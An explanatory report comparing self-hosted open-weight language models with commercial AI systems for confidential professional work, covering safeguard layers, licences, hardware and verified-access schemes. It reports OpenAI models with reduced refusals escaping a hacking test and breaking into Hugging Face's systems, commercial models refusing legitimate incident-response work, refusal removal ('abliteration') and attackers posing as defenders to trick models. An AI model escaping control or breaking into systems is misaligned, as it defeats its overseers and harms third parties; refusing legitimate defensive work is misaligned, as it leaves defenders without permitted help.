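# Open-weight language models as an alternative to commercial AI systems for sensitive professional work

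## What open-weight models and commercial systems are, and where their safeguards sit

An open-weight language model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Two of the best known are Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Qwen, from Alibaba. With commercial systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the vendor keeps the parameters on servers it controls, sells access, and receives every prompt a customer types. The difference matters mainly to people and organisations that handle sensitive material, such as a defence lawyer with a client's account of a killing, a hospital with patient records or a police unit with a seized phone. They may not be free to send that material to an outside company, and a commercial system may decline to work on it if they do. Some have turned to open-weight models on their own machines, and some of those use versions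 that other people have altered so that they no longer refuse requests.

Whether that is a sensible trade depends first on what comes with a download and what stays behind with the vendor.

### Weights, and what it means to run them

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly small program that does arithmetic with them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the arithmetic turns the start of a text into a good guess at what comes next. Later rounds of training adjust them again so that the model behaves like an assistant.

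The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of how much developers share their models. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next levels, customers can use it through an app, use it through code, or adjust it on the vendor's machines. The vendor keeps the weights in all of these cases. An open-weight release gives users the weights, and a fully open release adds the training data and code, with no restrictions on use.

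Running a downloaded model is fairly simple with the right hardware. The user downloads the files, usually from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and loads them with a serving program. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives a one-line command to install one such program, vLLM, and another to start the model. vLLM then accepts requests at an address on the user's own machine, and the prompts stay on that machine. The requests use the same format as OpenAI's paid service, so software written for a commercial system may need little more than a new address.

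Many people use open-weight models without self-hosting, by paying a company to run the model on its servers. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, calls these companies managed inference providers and says they may offer support and contractual protection, but that using one means another vendor handles the data.

Calling a model "open-weight" also claims less than calling it "open source", though the press and the companies often use the terms interchangeably. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2 or Pythia from EleutherAI. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia has published much of their data but not all of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen prominent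 releases and found none that supplied the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. A hospital can therefore test an open-weight model as much as it likes but usually cannot find out what data it was trained on.

Open-source software mostly comes under a few standard licences that lawyers know well, but open-weight licences are increasingly custom-written. Cooley lists the terms to look for: limits on commercial use or volume, banned uses, branding requirements, and bans on using the model's output to train a competitor.

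### The layers of protection in a commercial system

A commercial system is a model plus many components built around it. The first protection is the choice of training data. A model has trouble helping with a subject that its training data didn't cover, so a developer can leave dangerous material out. How well this works depends on the subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports good results for knowledge related to biological weapons, but leaves open whether the method can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot has since removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts (Constantin,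 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only a small part of what the new training had added.

The next step is safety tuning, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests and the answers it should give, and on known tricks for getting around refusals. This changes the weights, so the tendency to refuse becomes part of the model.

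The remaining layers sit outside the weights. System instructions are text that the vendor places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, describing the model's role and the subjects it should avoid. Classifiers are separate models that inspect requests or answers and can block them or send them to a different model. Account checks establish who the customer is and may require a payment card or proof of identity and profession.

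Monitoring covers many conversations at once, which can help a vendor notice a harmful task split across separate chats. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who does this with innocent-looking questions, asking in one chat how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch. A classifier that checks one question at a time has little evidence of the task, while someone who can read the whole account has more.

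Finally, the vendor can withdraw access from one customer or from everyone. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 but restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month and which the company cannot recall.

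| Layer | Where it sits | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | In the weights | Stays; the hardest to reverse |
| Safety tuning | In the weights | Stays until someone trains or edits it away |
| System instructions | Text the vendor supplies | Gone; the user writes new ones or none |
| Classifiers | Separate models on the vendor's servers | Gone, unless the user installs some |
| Account checks | The vendor's sign-up process | Gone |
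| Monitoring | The vendor's logs | Gone; the user may keep logs |
| Withdrawal of access | The vendor's control of its servers | Gone |

Two of the seven safeguards therefore remain, and one of them is weak. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them tedious. Choices about training data last longer. Bengio and colleagues cite research which found that leaving out harmful examples was ten times as effective against hostile retraining as adding defences afterwards.

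A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after releasing them, so a cautious developer has to consider the risks beforehand. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two more weeks because, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model had become better at finding security holes than Z.ai had planned.

A self-hosted model can still have the outer layers of safeguards. A hospital can write system instructions, install a classifier, decide which staff get a login and keep its own logs. But no outside party imposes these safeguards regardless of what the user wants. That matters a great deal if the user is a criminal, but for a well-run institution it mostly means taking on the work itself. Cooley lists the institution's responsibilities as access controls, usage monitoring, content safeguards, vulnerability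 management, and compliance with privacy and breach-notification rules.

### Self-hosting and refusal removal are separate choices

An unmodified open-weight model running on a law firm's server keeps the safety tuning it had when its developer published it. It still declines some requests, because moving a model to a different server does not change its behavior.

Refusal removal means altering a model's weights, through further training or direct editing (which users call abliteration), until the model no longer declines requests. Users don't need to know how to do this, because other people share the altered models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

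A person can want to self-host a model without wanting its refusals removed, or the reverse. A family lawyer who worries only about client confidences can self-host Qwen exactly as Alibaba released it. A novelist who is tired of refusals can use an "uncensored" model on a hosting company's website, but that company's server then receives everything the novelist types. A need for privacy is not a reason to remove a model's refusals, and the harm done by models without refusals is not a reason to avoid self-hosting altogether. People often conflate the two choices when arguing about open models, so the evidence on each needs separate treatment.

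An organisation can weaken a model's safety tuning without intending to. Many organisations fine-tune a model, meaning that they train it a little further on their own documents. Casper and colleagues note that even well-meant fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe before.

### The leading models at the end of 2026

Hedlin (2026) notes with some alarm in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro as the strongest overall and puts it about three months behind the best closed models. Moonshot made the 2.8-trillion-parameter model by giving Kimi K3 a great deal of further training, according to its Kimi blog. It published the weights in November under its own licence.

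Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, and its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, also shows a custom licence. The terms are mild for most professionals. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that they allow local use, fine-tuning and commercial use, and require a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. A sister model, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, uses the standard MIT licence, which permits nearly any use as long as the copyright notice stays in place.

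Alibaba's Qwen family includes models of many sizes. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, gained popularity on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model, and developers have built more than 170,000 variants of Qwen models. The other major Chinese developer is DeepSeek, whose current release is V4.1-Flash. More than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences, according to an earlier Hugging Face survey cited in 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), so custom licences like Moonshot's are not typical.

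Several developers outside China also publish open-weight models. Amazon released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. Its page lists a licence that Amazon wrote for it. Raschka ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models and about six months behind the leading closed models. Nvidia (Nemotron), Thinking Machines Lab (Inkling), Meta (Muse Spark Open) and OpenAI (gpt-oss) also publish weights. Mistral is the main European developer, and its trillion-parameter Large 4 became downloadable in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

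### What hardware they need

A model has to fit in memory to run at a useful speed, and the sum is simple: the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. A byte is eight bits. Z.ai's page marks the GLM-5.3 files as eight-bit, so one byte per parameter. Users often compress a model to four bits, half a byte, and accept a small loss of quality. For a model the size of GLM-5.3, which ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) gives as 753 billion parameters, and for Qwen3.8-27B, that comes to:

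- 750 billion × 0.5 bytes = 375 gigabytes
- 27 billion × 0.5 bytes = 13.5 gigabytes

Both models need extra memory for the text in progress, and more for long documents. The smaller model fits on one gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, or on a good laptop with 32. The larger one would nearly fill five data-centre cards of 80 gigabytes each, so in practice it needs a server with eight. Harsher compression helps a little. KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for GLM-5.3, or just over two bits per parameter, and still calls the hardware barrier brutal. GLM-5.3 is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters for each word. This saves computation, but the whole model must still be held in memory.

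By the same calculation, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 1.4 terabytes, which is too much for two of those eight-card servers. Ergo is smaller, but Amazon tuned it for its own chips, and it is unclear how easily others will be able to run it at first, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

A large law firm or a hospital group could buy the eight-card server, but a sole practitioner will run something like the 27-billion model, and Kimi's headline scores are a poor guide to how that model performs. Mozilla estimates that, on a general capability index, the best model that runs on one server is ten points below the top, and the best that runs on a single card is twenty-three points below. Smaller models also get far more use. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) cites Hugging Face's summer survey, in which models above 100 billion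 parameters account for about 1% of all downloads from the site where the size is known.

### Three complaints about commercial systems

Confidentiality is the clearest reason for professionals to accept the trouble of running an open-weight model themselves. Using a commercial system means sending text to another company, which a duty of secrecy may forbid or allow only under certain conditions. The vendor cannot simply promise never to look at the text, because monitoring for misuse involves looking at it. Self-hosting addresses this concern directly and does not require modifying the model.

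Refusals are harder to deal with. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about the weak points in a country's defences against biological attack, which a teacher, a civil servant or an attacker could ask in the same words. A system that refuses as a precaution will turn away the civil servant too, and people who investigate abuse, fraud or malware routinely ask such questions. Self-hosting may solve only part of the problem. If a vendor's classifier was blocking the requests, it no longer does so once users run the model themselves. If the refusals came from safety tuning, they are in the weights and remain, which leads some users to look at refusal removal.

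The third complaint is dependence on a vendor, who can raise the price, change the model's behaviour, retire the model or close the account. An investigator who has to repeat an analysis in court two years later needs the same model to still be available. Amazon (2026) presents Ergo as a response to customers who said that open weights put them in control of their AI. Open-weight developers also raise prices. Mozilla records that DeepSeek raised its own service's output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times in August 2026. But customers can take the same weights to another host or run them on their own hardware.

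## The case for professionals running open-weight models themselves

Advocates of self-hosting argue that professionals sometimes need a model that will do a particular job immediately, without the material leaving their premises, and that no vendor can promise this. They rarely claim that open-weight models are better than commercial ones. Their best example of this need is from July 2026, when a company asked leading commercial models for help during an emergency and the models refused much of the work.

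### The Hugging Face investigation

That July an AI agent broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. An AI agent is a model that carries out actions on computers instead of only answering questions. This one was active from 9 to 13 July and reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that the company's services use to connect to each other. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had shut the agent out and had found no tampering with the public models on its site. It did not yet know whether the agent had reached customers' data.

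To find out what had happened, the security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which would take one person about seven working weeks at a minute per event. The team wanted a timeline of the attack, signs that would help identify the intruder elsewhere and a list of the credentials it had touched, and had to separate real damage from decoys. Language models suit this kind of work, and Hugging Face had noticed the break-in because it already used one to sort its security alerts.

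The team started with commercial models. The first disclosure did not name them, but a longer report later that month identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

An intrusion log consists largely of the attacker's commands and malicious code, so a classifier that inspects a request containing one finds the material it is designed to catch. The log does not contain the facts that would show the request is legitimate, such as who owns the servers. The user can supply those facts, but an attacker could make the same claims. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models into helping by posing as defenders.

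Anthropic knew its safeguards would catch innocent users. On 30 June, two weeks before Hugging Face needed help, it wrote of Fable that "a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier". The Stack, a technology news site, quoted the passage in its coverage of the break-in.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the predecessor of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and ran it on its own infrastructure. The company says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also meant that the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, never left the company, although the team had not switched for that reason.

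The company advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model before an incident and have it ready on their own machines, so that a vendor's guardrails can't lock them out and stolen credentials stay in-house. It added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its co-founder Clement Delangue went further on X, writing that defenders everywhere, not only a selected few, need "more powerful models without restrictions".

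The case supports self-hosting much more than it supports removing a model's refusals. Hugging Face names the standard release of GLM-5.2 and mentions no changes to it. The team was able to finish the job despite any safety tuning Z.ai had put into the weights.

When Hugging Face published its first account, it did not know whose models had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that they were its own. OpenAI had reduced some of the models' refusals for an internal test of hacking ability, and during the test they escaped onto the internet. The attacking models were therefore less restricted than the ones Hugging Face had. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters that this kind of regime leaves defenders at "an asymmetric disadvantage" and that the gap will widen as open models improve.

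Two models refused a large part of one company's requests in one week, but that is weak evidence of how often they refuse legitimate work, which only systematic tests can measure. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, from the AI newsletter The Batch, adds a second anecdote: "my team recently had our own version of Hugging Face's experience". Hugging Face also has a stake in its own account, since its business depends on people using open models. But Anthropic's own description of its classifier makes Hugging Face's account easy to believe.

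A smaller company might not have been able to do the same. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), so it is as large as GLM-5.3 and just as demanding to run. A commenter under Hugging Face's disclosure asked what a firm without such hardware should do, and whether a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model would be enough. Someone replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's desktop AI computers. That may well be right, but it doesn't answer whether the smaller model could have done the analysis.

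In response to the incident, OpenAI said on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, a form of verified access. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told Reuters that vendors should "rethink the architecture of access rather than abandon safety". Hugging Face could use this help to strengthen its defences, but the offer came eight days after the attack had ended, and a security team that hasn't arranged access in advance may need help sooner.

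### Safeguards set for the average customer

The British law firm Mishcon de Reya sees the Hugging Face case as one instance of a wider mismatch. Its *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) responds to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The firm accepts much of Amodei's worry about open weights, which nobody can withdraw after release.

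The firm says that it and others in its industry often find closed models better for general analysis and drafting. It says they use open-weight models when data cannot leave their systems, as with classified or legally privileged material (what a client tells a lawyer in confidence), when someone else must be able to reproduce the research, and when the work needs an audit trail for a regulator or a court.

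Companies hire security testers to attack their systems before criminals do. Mishcon de Reya reports that vendors regularly refuse to help with this work, even when the tester has a contract and written authorisation. Its examples are authorised attacks, reproducing a known flaw on a system the tester has permission to assess, and examining an attacker's tools. The firm considers running open weights locally "currently the only way to do that work reliably".

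Its explanation is that vendors' guardrails are "calibrated for the median consumer" and fit regulated professional work badly. This seems to describe the vendor's problem accurately. A vendor with hundreds of millions of users has to pick a threshold for refusing requests from people it knows very little about. If most people who ask how to break into a server don't have permission, a cautious threshold is reasonable for the group but wrong for a penetration tester with a signed contract.

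Mishcon de Reya goes too far in writing that safeguards at the vendor's end "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else". The firm concedes in the same article that restricting access to weights makes attacks harder for less capable attackers, and there is no obvious reason why a vendor's refusals wouldn't do the same. The claim is more plausible for the attackers the firm has in mind, such as a state, an insider or a laboratory that has turned off its own models' refusals.

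The firm says the better answer is probably "tiered access with real accountability attached", in which a vendor would relax its safeguards for users who can show who they are and who answer for what they do. It does not conclude that professionals should simply run unrestricted models, and it says its argument is no case for a loophole. On this view, self-hosting is a stopgap for tasks that vendors refuse, until they offer something that works for professionals. Some data would still need to stay in-house.

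All of the refused tasks in the article come from security. Mishcon de Reya gives no example of a model refusing ordinary legal work, such as summarising witness statements in a murder case, and no count of refusals in any field. For a criminal barrister or family solicitor, its argument for open weights therefore rests on confidentiality and record-keeping.

The firm also argues that because vendors charge by the amount of text a model processes, owning the hardware becomes cheaper at some volume. It thinks many low-end and mid-range tasks are closer to this point than people assume. An instructor at SANS, a security training company, makes a similar case to forensic investigators, who often have very large amounts of data to process. The instructor teaches a course on local models and so has a stake in the answer, but the reasoning is sound. A model makes good use of an expensive server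 if it works through logs all day and night, but not if it only drafts a few letters a week.

### Uses in journalism and public services

Journalists encounter both refusals and confidentiality concerns. The programme of Dataharvest (2026), a European conference for investigative reporters, included a session on what to do when "prudish language models refuse to process what you are investigating", or when the material is too sensitive to send to a large technology company. The speakers' example was NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, which has run AI models on its own and leased machines for several projects.

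In one of them, NRK and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed 9,000 court verdicts and found that wealthy defendants received more lenient sentences than poor ones. In another, NRK's team reviewed more than 1,000 adult films. A commercial system might well decline the film project, because its safeguards are partly meant to keep the model away from sexual material. With the verdicts, the concern is more likely privacy. Verdicts can describe traumatic events in people's lives, and a reporter may reasonably not want to send thousands of them to an outside company.

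NRK's leased machines are a compromise, since the newsroom still has to trust the company that owns the hardware.

mySociety, a British charity that builds websites for dealing with public bodies, has more modest needs. In mySociety's *Running open LLM models*, the charity explains that it uses a version of Llama, Meta's older family of open-weight models, to help flag immigration correspondence on WhatDoTheyKnow, its site for freedom-of-information requests. Staff fine-tuned the model for this one job. Sorting messages into "immigration" and "everything else" does not require a model that can prove theorems, and a small model with some extra training can be quite enough.

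The same article describes an experiment with survey replies from WriteToThem, a site that helps people contact their politicians. mySociety asks respondents to leave out personal information, but enough of them include it that the charity treats the whole dataset as private. A staff member wanted readable descriptions of the main groups of replies without sending the replies anywhere. They used a seven-billion-parameter version of Ai2's OLMo-2, which just fitted on a laptop's graphics chip after compression.

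Running OLMo-2 on a laptop worked, but setting up the software was "a bit fiddly", the model ran more slowly than OpenAI's service, and it needed more detailed instructions. The writer still concluded that a laptop could give useful results without an outside service, which meant the charity could use a model for tasks where it considered OpenAI unsuitable. Small models have improved a good deal since OLMo-2, so a charity starting today should have an easier time.

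Neither mySociety project involved refusals. A commercial model would probably have given the staff member better descriptions faster. The charity accepted a slower and weaker tool because it would otherwise have had to share the data or leave the work undone. People who handle other people's secrets are often in the same position, so for them the relevant comparison is between an open-weight model and no model.

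### The Pentagon and Anthropic's terms of use

mySociety also worries about depending on one vendor, which may raise its prices or withdraw a model. In 2026 Anthropic's customers discovered another risk, which was that the vendor might fall out with the government.

The dispute began over Anthropic's contracts for national security work, which forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Defense Department to add an "any lawful use" term to its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates from the later court opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered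 its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The statute behind that order defines a "supply chain risk" as the risk that someone will sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. The label affected many people who had no part in the argument. By April, according to MeriTalk, a news service for government technology, defence contractors could no longer use Claude for Pentagon work, although they could still use it elsewhere.

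The Pentagon argues that the military cannot rely on a company that "might pull the plug at any time" because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Apart from the politics, advocates of self-hosting have been making the same argument about dependence to hospitals and law firms.

The courts have split over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. In August, federal district judge Rita Lin struck it down and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not suggest a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September, two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate designation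 made under a different statute, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic was weighing its options after the ruling.

The majority's reasoning is relevant well beyond the military. Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The department was therefore unsure whether the model would work when it was needed. A security team responding to a break-in has the same worry about its vendor.

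The comparison has limits, though. Few professionals want a model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and many would be glad to buy from a company that refuses such work. Self-hosting also wouldn't have helped the defence contractors much. The statute lets the department bar contracts and subcontracts that use a particular supplier, and that power doesn't obviously depend on whose servers run the software. A contractor that replaced Claude with a Chinese open-weight model could easily have faced the same problem.

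### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A second clash with the government affected all users of Anthropic's newest models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safeguards and is for general use, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to selected organisations. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*).

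Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order had arrived at 5:21 that afternoon without specific details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied.

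On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set conditions, including that Anthropic report malicious activity to the government, and reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Switching vendors would not have been a reliable solution, because OpenAI had limited its newest model to vetted partners at the government's request.

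This is a strong argument for customers outside the United States. The order was aimed at them, though they had broken no rule and had no say in it. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". A hospital in Lyon that runs downloaded weights on its own server can still fall behind when a government restricts new models, but nobody in Washington can switch off the model it already has.

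The practical damage in June was probably small. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* confirms that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, so users of older hosted models lost nothing. The public had had Fable 5 for only three days, so few firms can have built much on it. Any that had could fall back on a somewhat older model for nineteen days. People who rely on open-weight models always use something a little behind the best, so it is hard for them to call this a disaster.

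The suspension matters more as a precedent, because a future order might cover models that customers have relied on for a year. It also changed Fable, which returned with stricter cybersecurity safeguards two weeks before Hugging Face's security team asked it to read an attacker's log. The new safeguards may not explain every refusal, since Opus declined work too, but customers could not keep the earlier version.

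A firm can keep using commercial systems for most of its work and hold a tested open-weight model in reserve, which is roughly what Hugging Face recommends. The preparation can be cheap. mySociety writes its software so that staff can swap models without changing the rest of the program, even for tasks where it would be happy to use OpenAI. When it needed a larger machine for an experiment with public data, it rented one for about 80 cents an hour.

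## The case for commercial systems, with wider access for verified users

Supporters of commercial systems can agree that vendors refuse too much legitimate work and still think self-hosting is the wrong remedy. They argue that vendors refuse because they don't know who is asking, so they should verify users and then help them. A hospital's security team, for example, would get help with a piece of malware once the vendor had confirmed who they were. The vendor could also notice misuse and stop it.

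### Why a single request tells a vendor so little

The abilities that let a security team find and fix a flaw also let an attacker exploit it, as Anthropic explains in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A penetration tester and a criminal may therefore send a model the same request. Suppose a hundred people ask a model to turn a published software flaw into a working attack, and five of them are criminals who word the request as the testers do. Each request then has a 5% chance of coming from a criminal, and even a better classifier couldn't improve on that estimate from the text alone, because nothing in the text distinguishes the criminals from the testers.

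Knowing who the users are helps. If a check of passports and company records turned away nine in ten criminals and one in ten testers, about 86 people would get through, and fewer than 1% of them would be criminals.

A user's history of requests also helps a vendor tell testers from criminals. A tester's requests over a month tend to concern a few systems belonging to a few clients, while a criminal might try stolen passwords against forty unrelated companies. If the second pattern is fifty times as common among criminals as among testers, seeing it raises the vendor's estimate that the user is a criminal from 5% to over 70%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a vendor would want to look at accounts and histories as well as single messages.

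Anthropic has special rules for its strongest models because, according to its *Covered Models*, some misuse is only "detectable across many requests". The company keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days by default and reviews them with automated systems.

An institution that hosts its own model can also search its logs for patterns of misuse. It knows its staff and which clients have signed which contracts, so it can probably judge better than any vendor whether an analyst's odd request is innocent. But it cannot see anyone else's traffic. If a criminal group uses twenty accounts to attack twenty hospitals, only the vendor behind those accounts can connect them. Pattern detection is therefore a stronger argument for commercial systems when the aim is to protect the public from a vendor's users than when a well-run hospital is deciding what its own staff should use.

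A vendor that can see the traffic may also fail to act in time. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity internally, according to OpenAI (2026). But by the time the two companies spoke, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun reconstructing it. According to The Record, it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's work. The models were running without OpenAI's usual safeguards, however, so the incident was not a fair test of how OpenAI monitors customers.

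### What a vendor can do when something goes wrong

A vendor can fix a weakness for every customer at once. The US government lifted its June ban on Anthropic's two newest models after the company added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. A vendor can also review a suspicious account's records and close the account.

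Vendors have contractual duties too. Anthropic's agreements with organisations include terms on notifying them of data breaches, and it signs the agreements that American health-privacy law requires for patient data. A hospital that runs a model on its own server has no supplier to share responsibility if records leak.

The contracts for verified access, however, put much of the risk on the customer. Under OpenAI's terms, a customer is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved logins. If someone misuses them and a third party sues, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual cap on the customer's liability does not apply. OpenAI may also suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. Security teams may welcome this power when it is used to stop a criminal immediately, but they could lose their own access just as quickly.

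Supporters of commercial systems also worry about the user's own employees. A self-hosted model with its refusals removed will help anybody with a login, including an administrator who wants to read a colleague's email or a trainee who is about to test the wrong company's server. Verified-access schemes have many rules to address this risk. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires organisations seeking its more permissive tiers to confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. OpenAI limits access to staff who need it.

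A careful institution could copy these rules on its own server, so the objection applies mainly to "uncensored" models in places with weak supervision.

Verified access is also narrower than refusal removal. Anthropic relaxes only its cybersecurity safeguards, and all its others, including those on biology, still apply to every member. An analyst who needs help with malware does not need a model that will also help with pathogens.

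### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its scheme on 5 February 2026, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. By April it was paying less attention to restricting what its models do and more to verifying who uses them, as Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The scheme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. OpenAI's help page and contract terms describe roughly this process:

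1. The applicant applies as an individual, a company or a government body. A company's administrator has to submit its application.
2. OpenAI checks an identity document and basic facts about the business. It may also ask about the applicant's security skills and the work they have in mind.
3. The applicant promises to do only authorised, defensive work. Individuals must also log in with a hardware security key, a small device that is hard for a thief to imitate.
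4. OpenAI decides. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval.
5. An administrator turns the access on for chosen staff or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, users must then switch it on themselves.

The two tiers are Daybreak Blue, for common defensive work such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in, and Daybreak Red, for organisations that carry out authorised attacks or look for unknown flaws. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red.

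Red gives users much more help with advanced attack techniques than Blue does. OpenAI tested its models on requests for these techniques and published the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offered only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, so most of Sol's refusals in this test must have come from its training.

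The test covered only the most sensitive kind of work, so the 2.0% is a poor guide to how Blue handles an ordinary intrusion log. But it suggests that a penetration tester with only Blue may still find the model unhelpful.

Blue members also get reduced refusals on only some of OpenAI's models. At the end of November, Blue relaxed the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept their standard safeguards for anyone without Red. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval.

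By 3 September, thousands of people at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Two thousand is a substantial number for a seven-month-old scheme, but a small fraction of the organisations that need to protect their computers.

### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's verification programme

Anthropic began more cautiously, with two separate schemes. Through Project Glasswing, it made Claude Mythos, its most capable model family for hacking and defence, available to organisations that look after critical software. The original Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams.

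Glasswing had roughly 50 partners in April, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June. Its members came from more than 15 countries and reportedly included Samsung and NATO, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

Glasswing also supports one of the best arguments for staged access, that it gives defenders a head start. If trusted organisations can use a powerful model before attackers have anything similar, they can find and repair flaws first. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). But finding a flaw does not repair it, and Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

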